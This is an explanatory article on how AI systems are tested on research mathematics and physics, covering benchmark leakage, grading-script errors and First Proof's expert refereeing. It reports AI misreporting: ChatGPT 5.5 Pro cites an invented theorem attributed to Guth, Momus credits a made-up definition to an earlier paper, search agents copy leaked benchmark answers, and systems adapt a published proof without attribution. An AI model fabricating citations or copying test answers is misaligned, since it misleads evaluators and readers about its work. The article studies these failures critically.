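In the first row, the score is lower on the held-out problems, as a leak would cause, but with only 53 of those problems, a gap of up to about 15 points could easily be chance. In Tier 4, scores are higher on the held-out problems (the GPT-5.2 Pro scores come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). Knowing the solutions can't have lowered a model's score, so the held-out problems in Tier 4 are probably easier for models, and that could hide a modest leak. These figures are reasonable evidence against large-scale cheating by these two models.

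Epoch AI's results don't settle what o3 could do in December 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that the organisation had no part in OpenAI's own evaluations. It suggests that the two sets of results may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or a different subset of the problems.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Supporters of secrecy can point out that a published question soon stops measuring what it was written to measure. Wang and colleagues found that a search agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. A private set also lets researchers compare models released a year or two apart on mostly the same problems, which First Proof doesn't allow. Difficult questions are expensive to write, so a test that discards them after one use can include only a handful.

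However, outsiders can't correct errors in questions they can't see. FutureHouse and a team at Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions and answers were public. When FrontierMath had been in use for about a year and a half, Epoch AI released a revision that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. To its credit, Epoch AI found and announced these errors itself, but until then everyone else had to accept scores based on the faulty version. Public questions also let specialists judge whether a problem is interesting or merely awkward, and whether its solution was already in the literature.

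Most of what angered contributors in the FrontierMath dispute had nothing to do with keeping questions secret, though the dispute is sometimes taken as a case against private tests. If its contract had allowed it, Epoch AI could have named the funder and said who could see the solutions, without revealing any problems. Keeping questions secret is easier to defend when the secrecy has an end date. First Proof keeps its problems private during testing and then publishes everything, so that readers can check the verdicts while the models are still current. FrontierMath has published only 12 problems, which is defensible for a test that tracks progress over several years but makes an independent audit of the rest more important.

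### What web search adds

Many test makers allow search because experts use it too. Epoch AI considers search valid on FrontierMath, where the problems are private and looking up papers is part of the work. But search can raise a score either by supplying facts and methods that the model then has to apply or by turning up the answer itself.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two by running Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions, with and without search, and having another model check whether the pages Tongyi read contained the answer.

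| Question set | Without search | With search | Questions for which the agent read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 8% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 1% |

Leaked answers could account for all of the gain from search on MedMCQA, but they account for little of it on the two hardest sets, MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Search added 12 points on MedXpertQA, where the agent read the answer to only 1% of the questions. It added 14 correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent found the answer online for only three questions. The checking model missed about a sixth of the leaks that people found on Medbullets, so the true leak counts may be slightly higher.

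Wang and colleagues estimate that leaked answers raised the agent's score on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4 percentage points, which is probably too high. The agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions where its searches returned no suspicious link, such as a link to a site that hosts datasets. Attributing that difference to leaks assumes that questions with and without suspicious links were equally hard. That assumption doesn't seem safe, because the agent did worse on MedQA and MedMCQA when suspicious links appeared. If only three questions had exposed answers, direct copying could have added at most 2 points.

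Other agents show larger effects. Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 25.4% to 38.6% with web access, although that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from research and how much from copying answers. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

The effect of search on unpublished proof problems is less certain. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch, the three systems with web search solved 9, 7 and 4 problems, while the two without it solved 3 and 0. The systems used different models, so these scores can't isolate the effect of search. Gilbert recalls mathematicians discussing the opposite pattern, in which proofs were more likely to be correct when the model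 had no web access. A controlled comparison would run the same system on the same new problems with and without search.

### When the question is new but the idea is not

Turning off search doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and new questions can still resemble old ones. For example, Problem 2 of First Proof's second batch resembles Schwartz's earlier theorem that a smooth paper Möbius band, made without stretching the paper, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For the new problem, he divided the band into triangles and allowed each triangle's edge on the band's border to shrink and its other two edges to stretch. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit.

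Before the test, he wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand the argument and translate it to the new kind of map. He added that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

One system, Princeton's Momus, simply quoted Schwartz's theorem, and the referees rejected its solution because the theorem doesn't apply to triangles that change shape. The other three adapted his proof, whose central step is to find two straight segments across the band whose images in space are perpendicular, lie in one plane and don't overlap. Two of them kept his labels, B, T, D and H. ProofCouncil never cited his paper. The UCLA harness cited two older papers on the subject but not his, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it only as background for the other half of the proof, which shows that bands close to the limit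 exist.

All three solutions passed because the referees were told not to mark a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" for bad citations. That verdict is right if the test is whether a system can prove a new statement. The failed attempt shows that the translation took real mathematical work, and mathematicians often adapt each other's proofs. ProofCouncil also found a six-triangle construction for the second half that surprised the referees.

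But the three solutions are little evidence of whether a system could have found the central idea. Schwartz spent about four years, on and off, on the original conjecture, and the systems started from his result. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told Castelvecchi that the problems no system solved tended to be further from the existing literature. A single total counts all problems equally, however close they are to published work, so it would help to report that closeness for each problem.

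That is hard to judge when a system doesn't say what it borrowed. First Proof scored attribution separately from correctness in its third batch, and the referees found adequate citations in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. The borrowing in Problem 2 was easy to spot because one of the referees was evidently Schwartz. A referee who didn't know his paper might have credited the systems with his idea.

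## Turning an expert question into one with a short, checkable answer

A referee may need days to check a proof, while a program can compare two numbers instantly. Many test makers therefore rewrite problems that call for a long argument so that the answer is one number or formula. The program checks only that answer, and the test makers assume that nobody could reach it without doing most of the work.

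### From "prove that" to "compute"

A textbook problem shows how the rewriting works, although a real test would start from an unpublished result. Straight lines, called chords, join every pair of *n* points on a circle. The task is to prove that the chords divide the disc into at most 1 + C(*n*, 2) + C(*n*, 4) regions, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* points.

The proof starts with the empty disc, which is one region. If we then draw the chords one at a time, each adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord it crosses inside the circle. As long as no three chords meet at the same point inside the circle, the total is 1 plus the number of chords plus the number of crossings. Every pair of points gives one chord and every set of four points gives one crossing, which proves the formula. If three chords meet at a point inside the circle, there are fewer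 regions.

To get a short answer, the question writer asks for the number of regions at one value of *n*. Five would be a bad choice because the counts for one to five points are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a solver who assumes that the number keeps doubling would get the right answer. Doubling first fails at six points, where the count is 31 rather than 32. With 100 points, the right answer is 3,926,176, while doubling gives a 30-digit number.

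The writer also has to state the question's conventions, which here are that no three chords meet at a point inside the circle and that only regions inside the circle count. A solver who included the area outside would answer 3,926,177 and be marked wrong despite understanding the problem. With the conventions stated, the checking script needs only one line to compare the submitted number with 3,926,176.

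But the rewritten question no longer requires a proof. A solver could have a computer count the regions for one to eight points, find that a degree-four polynomial fits all eight counts, and evaluate it at 100. The solver would get the right answer without knowing why the formula holds.

Some problems can't be rewritten to have a short, checkable answer. First Proof's question about ε-light sets is only whether a suitable constant exists. A writer could ask for the best possible constant instead, but someone would have to know its value, and finding it may be a much harder problem.

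### FrontierMath's format and its errors

FrontierMath is the best-known test of this kind. According to Epoch AI, the model submits a short Python function that must return the answer within 30 seconds. The model can run Python while it works and can use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A right answer earns one point and anything else earns none. The model is also told to explain its reasoning, but the explanation isn't scored.

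*FrontierMath* (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) asked for problems whose answers a solver would have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing most of the mathematics. At least one other expert reviewed each problem. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), describes four tiers of increasing difficulty. Tier 1 is close to hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 is at the level of advanced graduate courses, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early PhD. Tier 4 problems came from contributors, mostly professors and postdocs, who each did a few weeks of research in their own field and condensed the result into one problem that a program could mark.

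The review missed many errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty, because of an ambiguous statement, a wrong reference answer or a broken checking script. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that a checking script had been rejecting correct answers that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave to a Tier 4 problem. The statement of one public problem also contained a mistake, so several models that had correctly solved it as printed, with the answer 281,718,171,540, had received no credit.

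OpenAI then found more errors in the FrontierMath problems than expected. Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked what they flagged. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In the June revision, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 alone.

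The first estimate was so low probably because reviewers who read a solution tend to follow its argument, including its mistakes, while a model that solves the problem from scratch provides an independent check. That check was of little use in 2024, when models failed nearly every problem.

### FrontierMath's scores

The revision also makes the older scores hard to compare with the newer ones. If all 19 errors in Tier 4 had made the reference answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the original set, so some of the jump from 38% to 83% in the table below must come from the corrections. Scientific American reported the early figure for o4-mini. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives the figures for Deep Think, a Google model that spends extra computing time on each problem.

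| Model | Date | Problem set | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | November 2024 | Original | under 2% | – |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Original | about 20% | – |
| Best at Tier 4's launch | July 2025 | Original | – | about 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2025 | Original | 29% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | Original | – | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | early 2026 | Original | 50% | 38% |
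| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Revised | – | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | Revised | – | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Revised | – | 97.6% |

Two of the 43 problems left in Tier 4 are public, so GPT-6 Astra's score means it solved 40 of the 41 private ones. It also solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch. According to QbitAI, the web page with the sample problems once carried a warning that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

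### Derivations in physics

Physics derivations seem well suited to short, checkable answers because they usually end in a formula or a number, but famous results tend to be simple enough for a model to guess. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, point out that values such as 0, 1/2 and π turn up in many different systems, however one derives them. Their test, CritPt, has 71 research-style challenges that more than 50 physicists wrote from their own research. The physicists chose answers that depend on the details of the system, such as a decimal with several digits or a long formula. When a yes-or-no question was unavoidable, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if the model got them all right. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work, and its author and the organisers usually revised it at least three times.

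One of the published questions is about errors in a quantum computer. A circuit creates two entangled pairs of qubits, using one two-qubit gate for each. After each gate, an error occurs with probability *p* and is equally likely to be any of 15 kinds. Three of the 15 leave an entangled pair unchanged, so each pair is damaged with probability 12*p*/15, or 4*p*/5. The chance that both pairs survive is therefore (1 − 4*p*/5)². This is a warm-up for the full challenge, which adds a fifth qubit to detect errors. The full challenge's answer is a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials with coefficients such as 253952/50625, which is too specific to guess.

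CritPt was meant to state every convention, but it missed some. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, discusses a challenge that asks for the lowest energy of a set of interacting spins on a honeycomb lattice, with the strength of the interaction set to 1. The challenge didn't say whether this 1 multiplies pairs of Pauli matrices or pairs of spin operators, which are half as large. Both conventions are legitimate, but they give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert repaired the question by writing out the energy formula in full.

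### Are two formulas equal?

Even when everyone agrees on the conventions, a program has to recognise that (1 − 4*p*/5)² and 1 − 8*p*/5 + 16*p*²/25 are the same answer. Every method of doing this can mark a wrong answer as right (a false accept) or a right answer as wrong (a false reject).

One method is symbolic simplification. The script subtracts one formula from the other and uses an algebra program, usually the Python library SymPy, to try to reduce the difference to zero. If the reference answer is *x* and the model writes √(*x*²), the script rejects it unless someone has declared *x* positive. The script can also accept a wrong answer, because the program treats (1 − *r*³)/(1 − *r*) and 1 + *r* + *r*² as identical although the fraction is undefined at *r* = 1, which the question may have asked about. CritPt's script starts with SymPy's standard simplification and adds custom routines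 for formulas that SymPy can't handle.

Another method is to put numbers into both formulas and compare the results. Suppose a model answers the qubit question with 1 − 8*p*/5, which leaves out the last term. At *p* = 0.001 this gives 0.9984, and the right formula gives 0.99840064. A script that tolerates errors of one part in a million would accept the wrong formula. The choice of test points matters, because at *p* = 0.5 the values are 0.2 and 0.36, and the same script would reject it. Rounding can also make a script reject a correct formula. At *x* = 10⁻⁸, ordinary computer arithmetic evaluates (1 − cos *x*)/*x*² as 0, because it rounds cos *x* to exactly 1. The equivalent formula 2 sin²(*x*/2)/*x*² gives the correct value, 0.5.

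Some answers are too complicated to write as one formula, so the model submits a program. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) runs the model's function and the reference function on the same inputs, chosen to cover different ranges of the parameters. CritPt does the same for answers that have too many equivalent forms. If the right answer is |*x*| and every test input is positive, a function that wrongly returns *x* passes. A correct function may fail if it adds up a long series too slowly and hits the time limit.

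PHYBench, a set of physics problems that range up to olympiad level, gives partial credit based on how closely a model's formula resembles the reference formula. Its script turns each formula into a tree of symbols and counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. If *r* is that number divided by the size of the reference tree, an exact match earns 100 points, and any other answer earns 60 − 100*r*, with a minimum of zero. Changing one symbol in a tree of ten therefore leaves 50 points, even if that symbol is a sign that turns attraction into repulsion. Ansari and colleagues found a correct answer that received zero points. The problem asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*, that support a fourth. The reference answer was √6*P*/18, and the model wrote *P*/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 shows that the two are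 equal. SymPy simplifies one to the other automatically, so the fault was probably in how the script read the answer.

### How much marking errors matter

Ansari and colleagues, most of them physicists at Yale, wanted to know how often this happens. They took the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in the four tests in this table and asked specialists to decide what had gone wrong.

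| Test | How it compares answers | Failed questions | Marking error | Faulty question or reference answer | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rules | 56 | 40 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 74 | 48 | 26 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rules with a judge model | 22 | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Judge model | 98 | 4 | 86 | 8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on PHYBench rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after Ansari and colleagues removed 13 of the 100 questions and used a judge model instead of the old script to compare the answers. Removing the questions could have raised the score to 30.5% at most, so nearly all of the increase came from replacing the script.

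This is strong evidence against rigid scripts, but weaker evidence for judge models. The auditors looked only at answers that the graders had rejected, so they couldn't find wrong answers that the graders had accepted. A judge model that accepted every answer would have had no marking errors in this table.

The selection also favors the model on Humanity's Last Exam, where its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Ansari and colleagues excluded 86 of the 202 physics questions, all of which the model had failed in an earlier run. If it had scored zero on those 86, removing them would have raised its score to about 82% without any change in grading. The specialists may well be right that all 86 were faulty, but nobody looked for faults in the questions the model had "solved".

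CritPt is the hardest case to interpret. When the benchmark launched in 2025, GPT-5 scored 5.7%, or 12.6% with a code interpreter and web search. Artificial Analysis later measured 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on the 56 challenges they audited, before repairing any questions, and 87.5% on the 54 they kept after the repairs. They attribute most of the gap to the original grading. That may be right, but they couldn't see the official reference answers and had to derive their own. They also used a different judge and ran the model in a harness with tools, and tools had more than doubled GPT-5's score in the original study. Until somebody compares the two answer keys, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the original grading script. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original test among the firm's legacy evaluations.

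### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The main objection to short answers is that a model can get the right answer by bad reasoning, and better scripts don't help with this. It has happened on FrontierMath. When Tier 4 launched, models had solved only three of its problems in total, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified. In Epoch AI's account of GPT-5.2 Pro's results, the combinatorialist Jay Pantone said that the model's solutions to his two problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. The number theorist Ken Ono liked the solution to his problem but found the explanation somewhat lacking in rigour.

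A well-chosen question can make such shortcuts fail. One problem was still unsolved, and its author thought models got it wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had met the same problem in his research and found, when he attempted the proof, that the truth was more subtle. A question like this tests reasoning, because anyone who skips the proof gets the wrong number. Progress has also made the objection less pressing in some cases. When GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem, which was also Pantone's, he said its method was close to his own.

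To measure how far answers and reasoning can diverge, researchers have to grade both. The MathArena project, which tests models on new mathematics competitions, published early evidence of a gap in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). Experts graded models' full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and every other model scored below 5%, although leading models then matched top human competitors in contests that require only a numerical answer. Some of this gap may reflect difficulty, because olympiad problems are also harder than those in most short-answer contests.

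A model can be better at proofs than its short-answer scores suggest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that in July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. That summer, the public version of Google's model scored only 29% on the short-answer problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI described those tiers as a test of deep background knowledge and precise calculation, which an olympiad hardly requires.

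*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares grading the final answer alone with also grading the steps, using the same problems. The researchers rewrote inequality proofs as short-answer questions asking for either the best possible constant or the relation between two expressions. Judge models then checked the final answer and looked for faults in the steps, such as a general conclusion drawn from a few numerical examples. When every step had to be sound, even top models such as o1 scored below 10%, and scores fell by as much as 65.5 percentage points compared with grading the answer alone. Inequalities are an extreme case, since trying a few values often reveals the best constant. The judges could also be wrong about some steps, but such errors can't explain most of a gap that large.

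A program can check some of the steps too. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) describes a grading agent that splits a derivation into numbered steps and writes a SymPy script to check each calculation. This catches algebra mistakes, but not a correct formula applied where it doesn't hold, because every line of algebra could still be correct. In one problem from Humanity's Last Exam, a projectile explodes in flight, and GPT-5.6 Sol used the motion of the centre of mass to relate the places where the fragments land. Ansari and colleagues point out that the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places don't describe the system at any single moment.

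Grading only the short answer can also miss good reasoning. On another question from the exam, GPT-5.6 Sol found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, 192, but the model added their reciprocals. It scored zero, the same as if it had found none of the numbers.

### A proof question with short sub-questions

One compromise is to ask for both a proof and some short answers. Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) did this in *IMProofBench*, which began with 39 research-level problems written and reviewed by mathematicians. The main question in each problem requires a proof, which experts grade. The model also answers follow-up questions on the same material, each with a short answer that a program can check.

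For the chord problem, the main task would be to prove the formula. One follow-up question could be how many regions 100 points give. Another could be how many regions there are if the points are the corners of a regular hexagon. The formula gives 31, but three of the hexagon's diagonals meet at its centre, which removes one region, so the right answer is 30. A solver who had only fitted a polynomial to the general counts would probably say 31, while someone who understood the proof would know to check for chords that meet at the same point.

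The follow-up questions are scored automatically, so the researchers can test a new model immediately and keep the experts' time for the proofs. They don't replace the experts, though, because the model that scores best on them may not write the best proofs. In the first results, Grok 4 did best on the follow-up questions, with 52% correct, but GPT-5 wrote the best proofs and fully solved 22% of the problems.

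## Having experts grade full solutions

A program that compares final answers doesn't check the argument behind them, so someone who knows the field has to read it. Mathematics journals already do this by sending papers to referees, who check the argument and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. First Proof applied this procedure to AI systems in its second and third batches, in June and October 2026. Castelvecchi called the June round the most scrupulous mathematics test AI had yet undergone, and its organisers published enough of the paperwork for outsiders to see how the referees reached their verdicts.

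### From choosing referees to publishing their reports

The referees have to work in the problem's narrow field. Most mathematicians could follow the individual deductions, but only a specialist is likely to know whether a cited theorem exists, or whether a step that an AI system calls standard really is standard. For the June round, Abouzaid and colleagues asked each problem's authors to suggest qualified people, and after several rounds of invitations they had three referees for each of the ten problems. Qualified people with no connection to the problem are hard to find in fields this small, and Schwartz apparently refereed solutions to his own problem.

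The editors hid which system had written each of the 39 solutions by giving them random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so referees couldn't favour or punish a company's model for its reputation. But the referees knew that every solution was written by AI, so they could still be biased for or against AI work in general. Including a few human-written solutions would have tested for this bias. The referees also read several solutions to the same problem, and one referee reused a passage from a review of "another, similar, AI solution". A referee who has found a mistake in one solution will look for it in the next, which makes the comparison between systems fairer but the verdicts less independent.

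The scale had four verdicts. A solution was "essentially flawless" if the only objections were stylistic. It needed "minor revisions" if it had a few easily corrected errors, and "major revisions" if a flaw in carrying out its strategy would take significant work to fix. The verdict was "reject" if a referee saw no clear way to save the strategy. Solutions that received either of the first two verdicts passed.

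The line between minor and major revisions mattered most because it separated a pass from a fail, and some referees asked the editors where it lay. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knows the area fixing the error. The revision is minor if the referee is so confident of the outcome that nobody would need to review the correction, and major otherwise.

Under this test, the size of an error matters less than how predictable the repair is. In Problem 2, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited a smooth paper Möbius band to an author whose construction is not smooth enough. Citing a 1977 paper fixes this, so the referees did not lower the grade. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 depended on a claim about matroids (structures that generalise linear independence) and wrongly described the claim as known. The referees thought the claim was probably true and had some ideas for proving it. But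 a proof would be new mathematics that somebody would have to check, so the solution failed.

The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Each solution went to two or three of them, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions, but each had to reach their own verdict and give the most weight to correctness. The editorial board then read the reports and settled on a single verdict for each solution. On 10 June it published the reports, its decisions and its reasons, but kept the referees' names secret. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the board also did not let photographers into the meeting.

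### The results of the June round

The board passed 17 of the 39 solutions and rejected 19. The other three needed major revisions.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
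| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |

The totals depend heavily on what counts as a pass. If only essentially flawless solutions passed, the four systems would have scored 2, 1, 2 and 0. If solutions needing major revisions also passed, they would have scored 7, 6, 6 and 1. The order of the systems hardly changes, so the table is better evidence of which system was stronger than of how much research mathematics any of them could do.

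ProofCouncil was credited with solving one more problem than the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but that lead rests on a debatable verdict. On Problem 3, Milojević and Sudakov's question about weighted sums, ProofCouncil settled only some values of *p*. All three referees still recommended minor revisions, because the mathematics was correct and partly new. If the referees had required a complete answer, all three systems would have tied at five, and the number of problems solved by at least one system would have dropped from seven to six.

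Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave that last figure as "six to seven" and explained that some answers fell on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold".

ProofCouncil also lost Problem 6 to a technical fault. OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness timed out, so it submitted nothing. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both received "essentially flawless" on that problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil plausibly would have too. In October, First Proof described ProofCouncil's new score of 9 as two more than in the previous batch, so it must have credited the system with 7 in June. Momus's developers reported that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls to the underlying model, so its score of 1 may be too low.

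### A new proof, a misquoted theorem and an invented one

Problem 5 concerns a random version of the equation for heat flow, which can describe the temperature along a rod whose ends stay at zero. Heat spreads along the rod, random noise disturbs the temperature at every point, and wherever the temperature is exactly zero it receives an extra, infinitely concentrated push. A probability distribution over temperature profiles is invariant if it does not change over time. The question is whether there can be more than one invariant distribution, and the answer is no.

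The people who posed the problem had written in advance that several classical methods wouldn't work because the push is too irregular. One of those methods uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with a simpler one that lacks the push. ProofCouncil first used the stochastic sewing lemma to bound the push's accumulated effect, which let it treat the push as a small disturbance and apply Girsanov's theorem after all. It showed that any event with probability zero in the simpler process's long-run distribution also has probability zero in the full process at a later time. Uniqueness then follows by a classical argument.

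All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. It used the sewing lemma differently from the authors' proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. A grader who checked only for the steps in the authors' solution might well have failed it.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also presented its proof for Problem 5 as complete. It correctly proved the easier part, that an invariant distribution exists. For uniqueness, it quoted a published result as if it held for every starting profile, but the result holds only for almost every one, meaning all except a set to which the invariant distribution assigns probability zero.

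A person wandering around one of two rooms with no door between them illustrates the difference. One invariant distribution spreads the person evenly over the left room. Under that distribution, the person almost certainly starts on the left, and anyone who starts there stays there. This does not cover someone who starts on the right, where a second invariant distribution exists. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's misquotation assumed that there was no second distribution, which is what it had to prove. It had labelled the stronger statement the "key point" of its proof. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors remarked that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

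The failure on Problem 4 was cruder. Guth had asked for a proof about how much a map from one four-dimensional box to another must stretch areas. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the result it had to prove, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a few lines. Guth's paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed, as could any careful reader who checked the paper. The misquoted theorem in Problem 5 is more dangerous because anyone who looks up the citation will find a real result that closely resembles it.

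Referees can often reject a proof without following it to the end. On the first page of its solution to Problem 4, Momus stated two inequalities in which enlarging both boxes by a factor *c* multiplies the left side by *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵, so neither can hold at every size. The UCLA harness based its solution to Problem 3 on a comparison theorem, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the same problem cited a lemma, but even a slightly weaker version of that lemma would give a form of an open conjecture, so the cited sources could hardly have proved it. On Problem 10, Momus invented a definition and credited it to a paper written before anyone had defined the concept in that generality. A specialist can make each of these checks quickly, but the last two require knowing the existing literature.

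### How often referees differ

A verdict is worth little if another qualified referee would have given a different one. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of solutions on which two graders agree, but graders who passed and failed solutions at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

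κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two graders each read the same 40 solutions, with these invented results:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader passes** | 12 | 4 |
| **First grader fails** | 4 | 20 |

The two graders agree on 32 of the 40 solutions, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Each grader passes 16 solutions, or 40%, and fails 60%. If their verdicts were independent, they would both pass a solution 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both fail it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the graders achieved, which is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

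Kappa can be low even when graders usually agree, if nearly every solution gets the same verdict. Suppose both graders fail 36 of the 40 solutions, and one passes two of the remaining four while the other passes the other two. They agree 90% of the time. However, each grader fails 95% of the solutions, so chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, and kappa is slightly below zero. On a test that the systems nearly always fail or nearly always pass, a low kappa may result more from the mix of solutions than from the graders, so it helps to report the raw agreement too.

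In First Proof's June round, the referees' recommendations are clear from the editors' summaries of their reports for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees agreed on 22 and split on two, both from ProofCouncil. On Problem 1, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions". On Problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. The board chose the harsher option both times. If we treat each of the 24 solutions as having two referees, observed agreement is 0.92, chance agreement is about 0.37 and kappa is about 0.87.

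That agreement rate is high, but the true figure could be much lower. The other 15 summaries don't make clear whether the referees chose the same verdict, and if they disagreed on all 15, they agreed on only 56% of the 39 solutions. The referees also worked in the same building and could talk to each other.

More reassuringly, none of the 39 summaries mentions one referee passing a solution that another failed. By contrast, when NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave a sample of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted each time. The tasks differed, though, because those committees also had to judge how important a paper was, while First Proof's referees mainly judged whether a proof was correct.

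### Why referees differ

Mathematicians don't agree on how much detail a proof needs. All four systems solved Problem 7, a topology question, and spelled out standard facts that a topologist would have skipped. The referees pointed out that, by that standard of detail, the proofs were missing some of the less familiar arguments. The right amount of detail also depends on the reader. Problem 1's authors needed several days to find their solution, but one referee thought that an expert who knew certain recent papers could do it in a few hours. That expert would presumably accept a proof that skipped steps the authors would see as gaps.

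Referees also differ over whether bad writing should count against a solution. The two referees for Problem 1 disagreed only about this. One found some statements hard to understand and asked for minor revisions. The other noticed that a passage describing the strategy was misleading, and perhaps false, but chose "essentially flawless" because the proof never used it. On Problem 7, the referees agreed that the UCLA harness's argument was correct but would not meet publication standards. It passed because the editors' rule was that a correct, comprehensible solution can't be graded below minor revisions.

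Some questions have no sharp boundary between right and wrong answers. Problem 9 asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a family of objects that the numbers count. Three systems found three different interpretations, none of them the authors' own. The referees liked ProofCouncil's best, though they found it a bit contrived. The UCLA harness counted pairs of a permutation and a partition that were not genuinely related, which the referees called slightly unnatural. All three passed, but no definition settles when an interpretation is too artificial to accept, and a stricter referee could have objected that the UCLA harness had only restated a formula in combinatorial terms.

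### The October round and its separate scores

A single verdict doesn't show which of these concerns lowered a grade. In June, "minor revisions" could mean a small mathematical error or a correct proof with missing citations, although the organisers marked the difference in their chart of results. In October, the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that they scored correctness from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as a correct solution.

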